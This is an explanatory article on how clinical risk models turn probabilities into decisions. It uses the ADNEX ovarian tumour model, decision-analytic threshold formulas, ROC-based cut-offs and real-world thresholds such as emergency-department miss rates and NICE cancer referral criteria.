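# Calibrated probabilities, yes-or-no outputs and the choice of operating points in clinical decision support

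## From a model's score to a clinical decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients information about a particular patient when they have a decision to make. Much of it uses risk models, which are statistical or machine-learning models that estimate the probability that a patient has a condition or will have an event later. Some are regression equations with a few inputs, and others are neural networks that process an electrocardiogram or a scan. Both kinds produce a number between 0 and 1.

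Clinical choices are coarser than a model's score. A surgeon operates or does not, and a family doctor refers the patient or does not. The usual way to turn a probability into a choice is to set a decision threshold, the probability at or above which the clinician acts. A software company can build the threshold into its product and show the clinician only the result, or it can show the probability and leave the threshold to the people making the decision.

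Ovarian tumours make a good running example. A woman with a benign mass can often have follow-up scans instead of surgery, while a woman with a malignant one does better in a specialised oncology centre. The firm diagnosis comes from pathology after surgery, so the choice of treatment has to rest on an estimate. In 2014 the International Ovarian Tumour Analysis (IOTA) group published a risk model for this purpose called ADNEX, short for Assessment of Different Neoplasias in the adnexa (the ovaries and the tissue around them). The group developed it on data from 5909 patients in ten countries, all of whom had surgery. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) reports that national guidelines in Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden include ADNEX, and that manufacturers have begun to build it into ultrasound machines.

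### One patient, from scan to action

ADNEX has nine inputs. Three are clinical: the patient's age, the blood level of the tumour marker CA125, and whether the examination takes place in an oncology centre. The other six come from the ultrasound scan: the largest diameter of the lesion, the proportion of it that is solid, the number of papillary projections (small growths on the cyst wall), whether the lesion has more than ten cyst chambers, whether there are acoustic shadows, and whether there is fluid in the abdomen.

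Take an invented patient. She is 50, her CA125 is 32 units per millilitre, and a doctor at an oncology centre finds a lesion of 64 mm with a solid part of 16 mm and one papillary projection. She has none of the other features. The review's supplement, *The ADNEX model for ovarian cancer diagnosis* (2024), gives the formula, which first computes four scores, one for each type of malignant tumour. The score for advanced (stage II–IV) ovarian cancer, leaving out the terms that are zero for her, is

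z = −14.916 + 0.0512 × age + 0.7655 × log₂(CA125) + 0.4305 × log₂(diameter) + 10.377 × p − 5.710 × p² + 0.390 × projections + 0.459

where p is the solid proportion, here 0.25, and the last term applies because she is at an oncology centre. For her this comes to −2.86. The same kind of sum gives −1.62 for a borderline tumour, −2.30 for stage I cancer and −3.61 for a metastasis from a cancer elsewhere.

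These scores are hard to interpret directly, so ADNEX converts them into probabilities. It first raises e to the power of each score, which gives 0.057, 0.199, 0.100 and 0.027, or 0.383 in total. The probability of a benign tumour is then 1/(1 + 0.383), about 72%. The remaining 28% is the probability of malignancy. About half of that is the probability of a borderline tumour, which ADNEX counts as malignant.

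Her probability of 28% is well above the 10% threshold recommended by an international consensus statement. At an oncology centre, this result supports advanced rather than conservative surgery. A smaller hospital would refer her to an oncology centre instead. With the same scan and blood result, ADNEX would give her a probability of 16% at the smaller hospital, because the type of centre is one of its inputs.

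Everything up to the 28% follows from patient data and a fitted equation. The 10% appears nowhere in the formula.

### What the screen can show

Software can stop at any point along this path, and the most basic output is a raw score. ADNEX does not show users a raw score, but the older Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI) does. The RMI dates from 1990, is based on 143 patients from one hospital, and combines CA125, menopausal status and five ultrasound features into a number from 0 upwards. According to *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2025), several national guidelines still recommend it, commonly with a cut-off of 200. *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* (Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues, 2020) compared six models in 4905 patients at 17 centres and found that an RMI of 200 corresponded to an average malignancy risk of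 45–50%. Clinicians who refer patients at 200 are therefore waiting until cancer is about as likely as not, but they cannot tell this from the score alone.

A probability from a calibrated model has a meaning that anyone can check. Among women given a probability of 28%, like our patient, about 28 in 100 turn out to have a malignant tumour.

Risk bands are coarser than individual probabilities. Radiologists use the Ovarian-Adnexal Reporting and Data System (O-RADS) to sort lesions by their ultrasound appearance. *From ACR O‐RADS 2022 to Explainable Deep Learning* lists its bands as under 1% (almost certainly benign), 1–10% (low risk), 10–50% (intermediate) and over 50% (high). A woman with a 28% risk would be in the same intermediate band as women at 11% and 49%.

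A yes-or-no output shows only whether the patient falls above or below a cut-off, and sometimes it also hides a choice about doubtful cases. The IOTA group's "simple rules" use five ultrasound features typical of benign tumours and five typical of malignant ones, and the result is "inconclusive" when a patient has none of these features or some of both types. To compare the rules with the other models, Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues counted every inconclusive tumour as malignant. This cautious choice is probably sensible, but a clinician who saw only "malignant" could not tell a clear case from a doubtful one.

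The last form is a recommended action, such as "refer to a gynaecological oncologist". Unlike "high risk", which only describes the tumour, it specifies a response. Software can also combine forms by printing the probability next to the recommendation or attaching an action to each band. For example, *Navigating Ovarian-Adnexal Reporting and Data System Magnetic Resonance Imaging (O-RADS MRI)* pairs the highest ADNEX risk category with an oncology referral.

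### Counting right and wrong answers

Once a threshold is in place, every patient is either flagged or unflagged, and researchers can compare that with what the tumour turned out to be. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, did so with data from transIOTA, a study that tested ADNEX on 894 women who joined it between 2015 and 2019, after the model's development. Of these women, 434 had a malignant tumour. The prevalence, meaning the share of the patients assessed who have the condition, was therefore 49%. At the 10% threshold the counts form what statisticians call a confusion matrix:

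| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 10% or higher | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Probability below 10% | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

This table gives four measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, 414/434 or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, 296/460 or 64%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, 414/578 or 72%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition, 296/316 or 94%.

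Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true diagnosis, which is unknown at the time of the decision, whereas predictive values are conditional on the model's result, which the clinician has. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues therefore consider predictive values more relevant in the clinic. But predictive values are still averages over a group. Our patient's estimated risk is 28%, which is above the threshold, while 72% of the flagged women in transIOTA had cancer. A clinician who knew only that she was flagged, and remembered the 72%, would put her risk far above the model's estimate.

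### Why a model has no single sensitivity

Moving the threshold changes all four measures. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, applied a series of thresholds to ADNEX probabilities in a dataset with a prevalence of 41%:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
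| 6% | 98% | 61% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 69% | 97% |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 76% | 94% |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 91% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

Every row uses the same model, patients and probabilities, and only the threshold changes. A sensitivity reported without its threshold is therefore uninformative, but Wynants and colleagues note that researchers quite often publish one that way. Any model can reach a high sensitivity if the threshold is low enough. A threshold of 0.1% gave a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, because it flagged practically everyone. Our patient, at 28%, counts as high risk in the rows for 6%, 10% and 20% and as low risk in the other two.

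The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a model's performance at every threshold. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against 1 minus specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the model flags, on the horizontal axis. Each point represents an operating point, the pair of sensitivity and specificity that one threshold produces in one population. For transIOTA at a 10% threshold, sensitivity is 0.95 and 1 minus specificity is 0.36.

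The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients with the condition above those without it. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. ADNEX reached 0.91 in transIOTA. The 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours in that study form 199,640 pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour, and ADNEX gave the malignant tumour the higher probability of malignancy in about 182,000 of them.

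The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so the size of the probabilities does not affect it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. No woman's predicted risk could then exceed 1%, and a clinic using the 10% threshold would flag nobody. The ROC curve is also unaffected by the size of the probabilities, and in its standard form it does not show which threshold belongs to which point. *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 3. The ROC plot* (Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a model that badly underestimated risk kept exactly the same curve, although it now sorted patients very differently at the 20% threshold. A high AUROC therefore means that a model ranks patients well, but it does not show whether acting on the model at a given threshold will help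 a hospital's patients.

### The same threshold in other populations

The operating point at a fixed threshold also changes with the patients. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 64% in transIOTA, where all the women had surgery. In the 2020 comparison by Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues, which included women under follow-up without surgery, the figures were 91% and 85%. More of those women had masses that looked plainly benign, which the model is less likely to flag. In 2025, Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues pooled studies of operated patients and found a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 77%, but in a new centre they would expect sensitivity between 71% and 99% and specificity between 46% and 92%.

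Predictive values depend on prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity hold still. Writing Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and P for prevalence,

positive predictive value = Se × P / (Se × P + (1 − Sp) × (1 − P))

Suppose that 10,000 women have the scan and 500 of them (5%) have a malignant tumour. With the transIOTA figures, ADNEX flags 477 of these and misses 23. It also flags 3,387 of the 9,500 women with a benign tumour. The positive predictive value falls from 72% in transIOTA to 12% (477/3,864), and false alarms rise from two for every five cancers found to about seven for every cancer found. The negative predictive value rises from 94% to 99.6%, but declaring all 10,000 tumours benign without a scan would be right 95% of the time.

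A prevalence of 5% is realistic for this example. In the 2020 comparison, 26% of the patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres and 2% among women who had at least one follow-up scan. However, the calculation somewhat underestimates the positive predictive value, since specificity tends to be higher where most masses are plainly benign. With the sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 85% from that study, the positive predictive value at 5% prevalence would be 24%, which is twice as high but still far below 72%.

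### What to show, and who chooses

The developers of ADNEX declined to propose fixed cut-offs in their practical guidance on using the model, because cut-offs depend on the clinical setting (Van Calster, 2015). Evidencio, a platform that hosts an online ADNEX calculator, likewise tells users on its *ADNEX model* page that there is no confirmed cut-off and refers them to clinical guidelines. Researchers nonetheless often treat ADNEX as a yes-or-no test. Barreñada and colleagues found five earlier systematic reviews of the model, all of which had assessed it only at a threshold of 10% or 15%.

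Wynants and colleagues argue that a calibrated probability is better for counselling and shared decisions because patients can apply their own thresholds. They also grant that emergency medicine leaves little room for deliberation, and that risk groups with a recommendation attached make decisions easier there.

Anyone who builds, buys or regulates such software has to consider what it should show and who should choose the cut-off. The software could show a score, a probability, a band, a yes or no, a recommended action, or some combination. The developer, a guideline body, the hospital, the clinician or the patient could choose the cut-off. These choices constrain each other, because software that shows only a yes or no needs a cut-off before the clinician and the patient see the result.

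## How a decision threshold follows from harms and benefits

The 10% threshold for ADNEX comes from outside the model. Decision analysis derives it from what a patient stands to gain or lose when the clinician acts. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer helped bring this method into clinical medicine with a 1975 article. In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi model a case in which the patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the physician has to decide whether to treat without knowing the diagnosis. A patient with the illness loses a benefit if the physician withholds treatment, and a patient without it is harmed if the physician treats.

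### Deriving the formula

Each decision can end in four ways, and each has a cost: C_TP for a true positive, C_FP for a false positive, C_FN for a false negative and C_TN for a true negative. "Cost" here means any kind of harm, not only money. For a patient whose probability of having the condition is p,

expected cost of acting = p × C_TP + (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of not acting = p × C_FN + (1 − p) × C_TN

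A healthy patient whom the clinician leaves alone loses nothing, so C_TN is usually zero. The benefit of acting on a patient who has the condition, B_TP, is the difference between C_FN and C_TP. The two expected costs are then equal when p × B_TP = (1 − p) × C_FP, and solving for p gives the decision threshold:

t = C_FP / (C_FP + B_TP)

The expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected harm only when the probability is above t. A chosen threshold also implies a ratio of harm to benefit, because its odds, t/(1 − t), equal C_FP/B_TP. Anyone who operates at a threshold of 10% is treating the benefit of one necessary operation as nine times the harm of one unnecessary operation, while a threshold of 50% treats them as equal.

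Wynants and colleagues calculate a threshold for ovarian tumours, measuring harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. They assign a missed cancer a harm of 95, because the diagnosis comes late and the patient does not get to a gynaecological oncology unit. A detected cancer has a harm of 15, because some patients die or become severely ill despite early detection, and surgery and chemotherapy also cause harm. A false alarm has a harm of 5, which is the risk of complications such as thrombosis or bowel obstruction when surgeons remove a benign tumour. The benefit of detection is 95 − 15 = 80, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

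For our patient, with a probability of 28%, the expected loss is 0.28 × 15 + 0.72 × 5 = 7.8 with advanced surgery and 0.28 × 95 = 26.6 with conservative treatment. For a woman with a probability of 3%, conservative treatment has the lower expected loss, at 2.9 compared with 5.3 for advanced surgery.

The inputs are rough, and a death and a severe complication count equally. If the harm of a false alarm were 10 instead of 5, the threshold would be 11%, and if it were 2.5, the threshold would be 3%. The harm also depends on what the clinician does with the result. Wynants and colleagues would expect a higher threshold for invasive surgery than for an MRI scan. They would also consider a false alarm more harmful where waiting lists for specialised care are long, because it delays treatment for someone who needs it.

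Combining these costs with their operating points for ADNEX shows how much the choice matters. Among 1,000 women at the same prevalence of 41%, 410 have a malignant tumour and 590 a benign one. The results would be:

| Threshold | Benefit-to-harm ratio it implies | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | False alarms | Deaths or severe illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16 | 98% | 61% | 8 | 230 | 80 |
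| 10% | 9 | 97% | 70% | 12 | 177 | 80 |
| 31% | 2.2 | 88% | 85% | 49 | 89 | 105 |
| 50% | 1 | 76% | 90% | 98 | 59 | 143 |

Thresholds of 6% and 10% perform equally well, so a clinic that accepts the harm assigned to each type of error can use either. The 31% threshold produces the fewest errors, about 138 compared with 238 at 6%, but 25 more women die or become severely ill than at 6%. This outcome is also worse than if all 1,000 women had advanced surgery, in which case 91 would die or become severely ill.

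### Two thresholds when another test is available

Clinicians can often order another test before deciding whether to treat. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for this case. The physician should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the physician should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

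Both follow from balancing expected costs as before. If the test has sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, and R is the harm of the test itself, then

testing threshold = ((1 − Sp) × C_FP + R) / ((1 − Sp) × C_FP + Se × B_TP)

test-treatment threshold = (Sp × C_FP − R) / (Sp × C_FP + (1 − Se) × B_TP)

Suppose that an extra scan for ovarian tumours has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and a harm of 0.5 on the scale above. The testing threshold is then 1.4% and the test-treatment threshold is 32%. Our patient's risk of 28% lies between them, so she should have the scan. A positive result would raise her risk to 78%, and a negative one would lower it to 4%, below the 6% at which surgery becomes worthwhile. For a woman with a risk of 40%, a negative result would still leave a risk of 7%. She would have surgery either way, so the scan would only add harm.

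The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give a similar example involving an exercise test. The probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal result and 76% after a normal one, so many physicians would conclude the test is not worth doing.

The two-threshold model treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this makes the testing zone too narrow when the test gives a continuous or graded result, because the physician can move the cut-off to suit the patient. For the woman at 40%, a stricter definition of "negative" might make a negative result reassuring enough to avoid surgery, so the scan would be useful after all.

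### The rule on the ROC curve

Many tests produce a concentration or a stiffness measurement instead of a probability, and the formula for t does not apply to these directly. The ROC curve offers a way round this. The best operating point is where the slope of the curve equals

((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (C_FP / B_TP)

The slope of the ROC curve is the gain in sensitivity for each additional percentage point of healthy patients flagged. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the benefit of the extra cancers detected exceeds the harm of the extra false alarms. The slope at the best threshold is therefore the ratio of healthy patients to patients with cancer, multiplied by the ratio of harm to benefit. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 in work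 on detecting electronic signals. With the prevalence, harm and benefit used by Wynants and colleagues, the best slope is (0.59/0.41) × (5/80), or 0.09. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 6% adds one percentage point of sensitivity and flags nine more percentage points of healthy patients. That is a slope of 0.11, slightly above 0.09, so the change is just worthwhile.

Prevalence appears in this formula but not in the formula for t, because a probability already takes prevalence into account and a raw test result does not. In an example from the National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, early detection of a slow-growing cancer adds 0.5 years of life and a false alarm takes away 0.05 years. The threshold probability is therefore 0.05/0.55, or 9%, in any population. But the best slope changes with prevalence. At a prevalence of 10% it is 0.9, which on the example's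 curve gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 83%. At a prevalence of 1% it is 9.9, which gives a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 99%.

At 1% prevalence, the cut-off with a sensitivity of only 42% does more good than the one with 80%. If 10,000 people have the test, the first cut-off finds 42 of the 100 cancers with 99 false alarms, for a net gain of about 16 years of life. The second, which was set for the population with 10% prevalence, would find 80 cancers but cause 1,683 false alarms, for a net loss of about 44 years.

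Colli, Fraquelli and colleagues (2016), in *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C*, applied the slope rule to stiffness measurements and biopsies from 728 patients. Doctors use liver stiffness to judge how much scarring the virus has caused and whom to treat first. The researchers asked ten Italian liver units to weigh the benefit of treating someone with the relevant degree of scarring against the harm of treating someone without it. For severe scarring, the average ratio of benefit to harm was 3.7 with the older interferon treatment and 10 with the newer, safer drugs. With the same test and the same patients, the best cut-off therefore fell from 9.4 to 6.8 kilopascals.

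Per 1,000 patients, the cut-off of 6.8 kPa would miss 20 with severe scarring and give 408 false positives. The usual cut-off of 9.6 kPa would miss 55 and give 98 false positives. If finding one more patient is worth 10 false positives, finding 35 more is worth 350, slightly more than the 310 added. However, the experts were told in the questionnaire to leave money out, even though the cut-off was meant to ration the new drugs because they were very expensive. At 6.8 kPa, about 69% of the patients would qualify, so the cut-off would do little to decide who should be treated first.

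### Cut-offs from statistics alone

Researchers often use a statistical criterion to set the cut-off instead of weighing harms explicitly, but each criterion has some weighting of harms built in.

The most familiar criterion is accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly. It treats all errors as equally bad, so C_FP equals B_TP and the best threshold for a calibrated model is 50%. *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) compares two invented tests on 1,200 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. Test A finds 140 of them with 100 false alarms, and test B finds 80 with 40 false alarms. Both have an accuracy of 87%, because A finds 60 more cases but also raises 60 more false alarms. Few doctors would call the tests equally good if the disease were dangerous but treatable. Swets and colleagues noted that some programs give only a yes-or-no output, and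 that the threshold they use is often unexplained and may simply maximise the number of correct decisions.

The Youden index, which dates from 1950, is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It looks neutral because it gives both measures the same weight. It equals the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal and is largest where the slope of the curve is 1. Setting the slope formula equal to 1 gives C_FP/B_TP = prevalence/(1 − prevalence), which corresponds to a threshold equal to the prevalence.

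In the ADNEX data of Wynants and colleagues, that means a threshold of 41%, with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 88%. A surgeon who used it would be valuing the detection of a cancer at only 1.4 times the harm of an unnecessary operation, whereas the study's cost estimates imply a ratio of 16. Under those estimates, 121 of every 1,000 women would die or become severely ill at the 41% threshold, compared with 80 at the 6% threshold.

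The implied weights also change with prevalence. Smits (2010) points out in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that the index weights one missed case as heavily as three false alarms at a prevalence of 25%, and one false alarm as heavily as three missed cases at 75%. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because it is more common in men. The index would pick the same point on the curve at both prevalences in the National Academies' screening example, because it depends only on sensitivity and specificity. That point, where the slope is 1, is close to the one with a slope of 0.9, which loses about 44 years of life at 1% prevalence.

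Smits objects to using the Youden index by default, but he finds it reasonable in some cases. It favours sensitivity when a disease is rare, which makes sense if a positive result leads only to a doctor's appointment, and specificity when the disease is common, which makes sense if a positive result leads to an invasive procedure. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* still recommends the index for evaluating any diagnostic test, although it also calls the choice of which error matters more a clinical decision and not a statistical one.

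Other criteria have the same weakness. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, a study of mental health questionnaires, compares five such criteria, including the point on the ROC curve closest to the upper left corner and the cut-off that flags as many people as have the condition. None of the five takes into account what happens to the patient afterwards. Wynants and colleagues warn that cut-offs chosen this way are also unstable, because another sample from the same population could produce a different one, especially if the samples are small.

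### The demand for 90% sensitivity

Doctors and researchers often start from a minimum instead, such as requiring a test for cancer to find at least 90% of cases. Van Calster and colleagues, writing for STRATOS, an international initiative that publishes guidance on statistical methods, argue that this requirement seems reasonable at face value but has no basis in decision analysis, because the threshold needed to reach 90% can differ greatly with specificity and prevalence.

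The examples above show that requiring a sensitivity of at least 90% can be too lax or too strict. In the ADNEX data, a threshold of 20% meets the requirement, with a sensitivity of 93%. But a threshold of 6% would find about 20 more cancers per 1,000 women, and the estimated harms and benefits justify the extra false positives. In the screening example at 1% prevalence, the optimal sensitivity is 42%, and requiring 90% would do more harm than screening nobody.

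People who set performance targets can reasonably reply that a laboratory with a new blood marker has no calibrated probabilities yet and needs some standard for deciding whether to continue. Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner (2007), in *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers*, argue that early trials should test whether a marker reaches the lowest sensitivity and specificity that would justify the next stage. They want researchers who set these minimums to state the prevalence and how serious false positives and false negatives are. Lord, St John and colleagues, in *Setting clinical performance specifications to develop and evaluate biomarkers for clinical use*, offer a practical guide to setting such minimums, because researchers often call a marker "promising" without explaining how patients would benefit.

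*Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers* describes how to calculate targets from the prevalence and the ratio of benefit to cost. The reasoning follows from the expected costs above. Acting on positive results is better than acting on no one only if

sensitivity / (1 − specificity) > ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (C_FP / B_TP)

In the screening example at 1% prevalence, the right-hand side is 9.9, so a marker with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of at least 91% to be better than doing nothing. At 10% prevalence, any specificity above zero would be enough. *Planning clinically relevant biomarker validation studies using the "number needed to treat" concept* describes another way to set such minimums. Clinicians say how many patients they would be willing to treat for each one who benefits, and their answers are converted into predictive values and then into a minimum sensitivity and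 specificity.

A target can also be appropriate when a limit is fixed. Swets and colleagues mention the goal of finding as many cases as possible while flagging no more than, say, 10% of healthy people, for situations in which a higher share would be intolerable. A clinic with a fixed number of scanner appointments is in a similar position. None of this justifies a flat 90% target, because defensible targets depend on prevalence, a weighing of errors or a real constraint, and change when these change.

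Whichever goal people choose, they can reach it by ranking patients by risk and acting on those above a cut-off. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* states that, for any fixed rate of false alarms, a cut-off on the likelihood ratio finds the most cases, and that such a cut-off can also minimise expected harm, however the two kinds of error are weighted. The likelihood ratio ranks patients in the same order as their risk, so the dispute over targets is only about where to set the cut-off.

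### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula for t needs calibrated probabilities. If a model gives 6% to women whose real risk is 12%, a clinic using the 6% threshold will operate only on women whose real risk is at least 12%. The ADNEX data of Wynants and colleagues contain a sign of this problem. Accuracy was highest at a threshold of 31%, but with calibrated probabilities it should have been highest at 50%. By their published figures, roughly 60% of the women with a predicted risk between 31% and 50% had a malignant tumour, so the model was underestimating these risks.

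Researchers can avoid the formula by trying many thresholds on a dataset and keeping the one with the least total harm from errors. *Label leakage unmasked* did this for a model that screens for autism. When a missed case was weighted 1, 2, 5 or 10 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best thresholds were 0.48, 0.34, 0.14 and 0.02, compared with 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.09 from the formula. The last pair differs most, probably because a threshold of 0.14 already caught 99.8% of the cases and going lower served only to catch the few that remained. In the separate transIOTA data, where ADNEX also underestimated risk, Van Calster and colleagues found the least total harm at a threshold of 6% for a ratio of 9 to 1, instead of the expected 10%. Such a search adjusts for a miscalibrated model, but the result depends on the particular sample.

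All harms and benefits also have to be on one scale. Gouvernet and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes different actions comparable, but they add that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and struggle to measure how much an outcome matters to them. They also observe that people accept the method more readily for planning health programmes than for treating individuals, which they attribute to its use of expected utility, an average over possible outcomes. However, t depends only on the ratio of C_FP to B_TP, so a clinician who judges that missing a cancer is about ten times as bad as an unnecessary operation can set a threshold of about 9%.

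The formula also assumes that every patient with the condition benefits equally from action, whatever their estimated risk. ADNEX counts borderline tumours as malignant, although they are less dangerous than advanced cancer. Suppose advanced surgery brings a benefit of only 20 for a borderline tumour, instead of 80. A woman with a 7% risk of a borderline tumour and no risk of any other malignancy would be above the 6% threshold, but her expected benefit would be 1.4 and her expected harm 4.7. The threshold for borderline tumours alone would be 20%.

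*Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) points out that the classic threshold accounts only for uncertainty about the diagnosis, and extends it to treatments that sometimes fail. In the simplest case, a treatment that works half the time has half the expected benefit, which would raise the ovarian threshold from 6% to 11%.

Models that predict future events need a different calculation. *The threshold model revisited* shows that the classic formula counts outcomes twice when the "disease" is the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. If a model predicts heart attacks, for instance, nobody has the condition yet when the decision is made, and everyone who takes a preventive drug is exposed to its side effects. The drug is worthwhile when the risk of a heart attack, multiplied by the share of heart attacks the drug prevents, exceeds the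 harm of taking the drug divided by the harm of a heart attack. If the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks and its side effects are a hundredth as bad as a heart attack, the threshold is 0.01/0.25, or 4%. This calculation holds only if the drug prevents the same share of heart attacks in people at low and high risk.

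## How clinicians, patients and guideline bodies set thresholds in practice

Reliable figures for harms and benefits are rare, as Wynants and colleagues point out, so most thresholds come from judgement. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, on either side of the usual 10%. A clinician who acts at 5% accepts that up to 19 women with a benign tumour may have advanced surgery for each woman with cancer who has it. At 10% the limit is 9, and at 40% it is 1.5. Clinicians at the two ends of the range therefore differ more than twelvefold in how they weigh an unnecessary operation against a necessary one.

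Our patient, with a probability of 28%, would have advanced surgery at a threshold of 5% or 10% and conservative surgery at 40%. Van Calster and colleagues assume that a risk below 5% is always too low to recommend advanced surgery and a risk above 40% is always too high to recommend a conservative approach. Between those limits, the weights may reasonably vary with the patient, the health system and the clinician.

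### Asking people for a threshold

The quickest method is to ask clinicians how many unnecessary interventions they would tolerate to find one case. An answer of N gives a threshold of 1/(1 + N). Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for a sensible range of thresholds instead of one, then checking how the model performs across it. In their example, a very cautious person might go as low as 1%, accepting 99 false positives for each case found. For severe illnesses the upper limit is usually no higher than 50%, because most people consider a missed case worse than a false alarm.

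Formal utility elicitation breaks the judgement into smaller parts. In a standard gamble, an interviewer asks a woman to choose between an unnecessary operation for certain and a gamble that carries some chance of a missed cancer and otherwise no harm. The interviewer varies that chance until she has no preference. If that happens at 10%, she regards the unnecessary operation as a tenth as bad as a missed cancer. A second gamble might show that she regards a detected and treated cancer as a fifth as bad as a missed one. If the harm of a missed cancer is set at 1, the benefit of detection is 0.8 and the harm of a false alarm is 0.1, so her threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. In a time trade-off, the interviewer instead asks how many years in good health would be worth as much as ten years with the illness. Health economists use such answers to calculate quality-adjusted life years, which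 combine survival and quality of life.

In choice experiments, researchers ask people to choose between pairs of options instead of asking about single outcomes. One screening programme might find 8 cancers with 100 false alarms, for example, and the other 9 with 120. Researchers repeat this with different numbers, then use a statistical model to estimate how many extra false alarms people would accept to find one more cancer. If people would accept 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

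All these methods ask people to imagine outcomes they may never have experienced, and the wording can affect their answers. In *Measuring Patient Tolerance for Future Adverse Events*, Chen, Cooper and colleagues (2014) asked lower-risk emergency patients with chest pain how high their risk would have to be before they would rather stay in hospital than go home. Because a preference that changes with the wording is a poor basis for a threshold, they also studied how the way the risk was presented affected patients' choices.

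### The miss rate emergency physicians accept

Chest pain is one of the most common reasons for an emergency visit, and no work-up rules out heart disease completely. Emergency physicians therefore discuss an acceptable "miss rate", the share of discharged patients who have a major adverse cardiac event (death, a heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart) within 30 days.

In 2018 a clinical policy from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) set the acceptable miss rate for suspected acute coronary syndrome at 1–2%. The committee assumed that most patients and providers would agree with this figure, according to the policy text, which Schnittke's teaching slides, *From Haystack to Needle*, still quoted in April 2026. ACEP Now's *How to Manage Suspected Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports that most emergency physicians aim for less than 1%, but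 that the committee doubted further testing does more good than harm once the risk is down to 2%.

Many physicians do not agree with the policy. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, surveyed 126 people at an emergency medicine conference in 2021. Half would accept a miss rate of only 0.01–0.1%, and 31% chose the policy's 1–2%. At the same conference in 2018, before the policy came out, 47% had chosen 0.1% or less, so there is no sign that the policy changed opinions. The sample was small and self-selected, and the researchers concede that the word "missed" may have made people think of negligence. In an earlier survey reported by MDedge, however, a narrow majority of responding emergency physicians considered 1–2% acceptable.

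The stricter figures are hard to meet. Many hospitals use the HEART score, which adds up points for the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. According to ACEP, a low score predicts a miss rate of 0–2%. A physician who insists on a miss rate of 0.1% could rarely discharge anyone on this score alone. Newer troponin tests get closer, and Schnittke's slides show an event rate of 0.1% for the lowest-risk group in a recent study.

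A miss rate also differs from a decision threshold. The miss rate is an average over all discharged patients, whereas the threshold is the highest risk at which a physician would still discharge someone. Suppose a physician discharges 900 patients with a risk of 0.3% and 100 with a risk of 3%. About six will have an event, a miss rate of 0.6%, although the physician was willing to discharge patients at 3%. A physician who instead applied a threshold of 0.1% to each patient would accept up to 999 unnecessary admissions for every necessary one.

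### Referral for suspected cancer in England

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service, uses a positive predictive value of 3% as the threshold for its recommendations on urgent cancer referral. If at least 3% of patients with a symptom or combination of symptoms turn out to have cancer, NICE recommends that family doctors refer patients with those symptoms urgently or order an urgent investigation such as an endoscopy. At exactly 3%, doctors refer about 32 people without cancer for each person with it.

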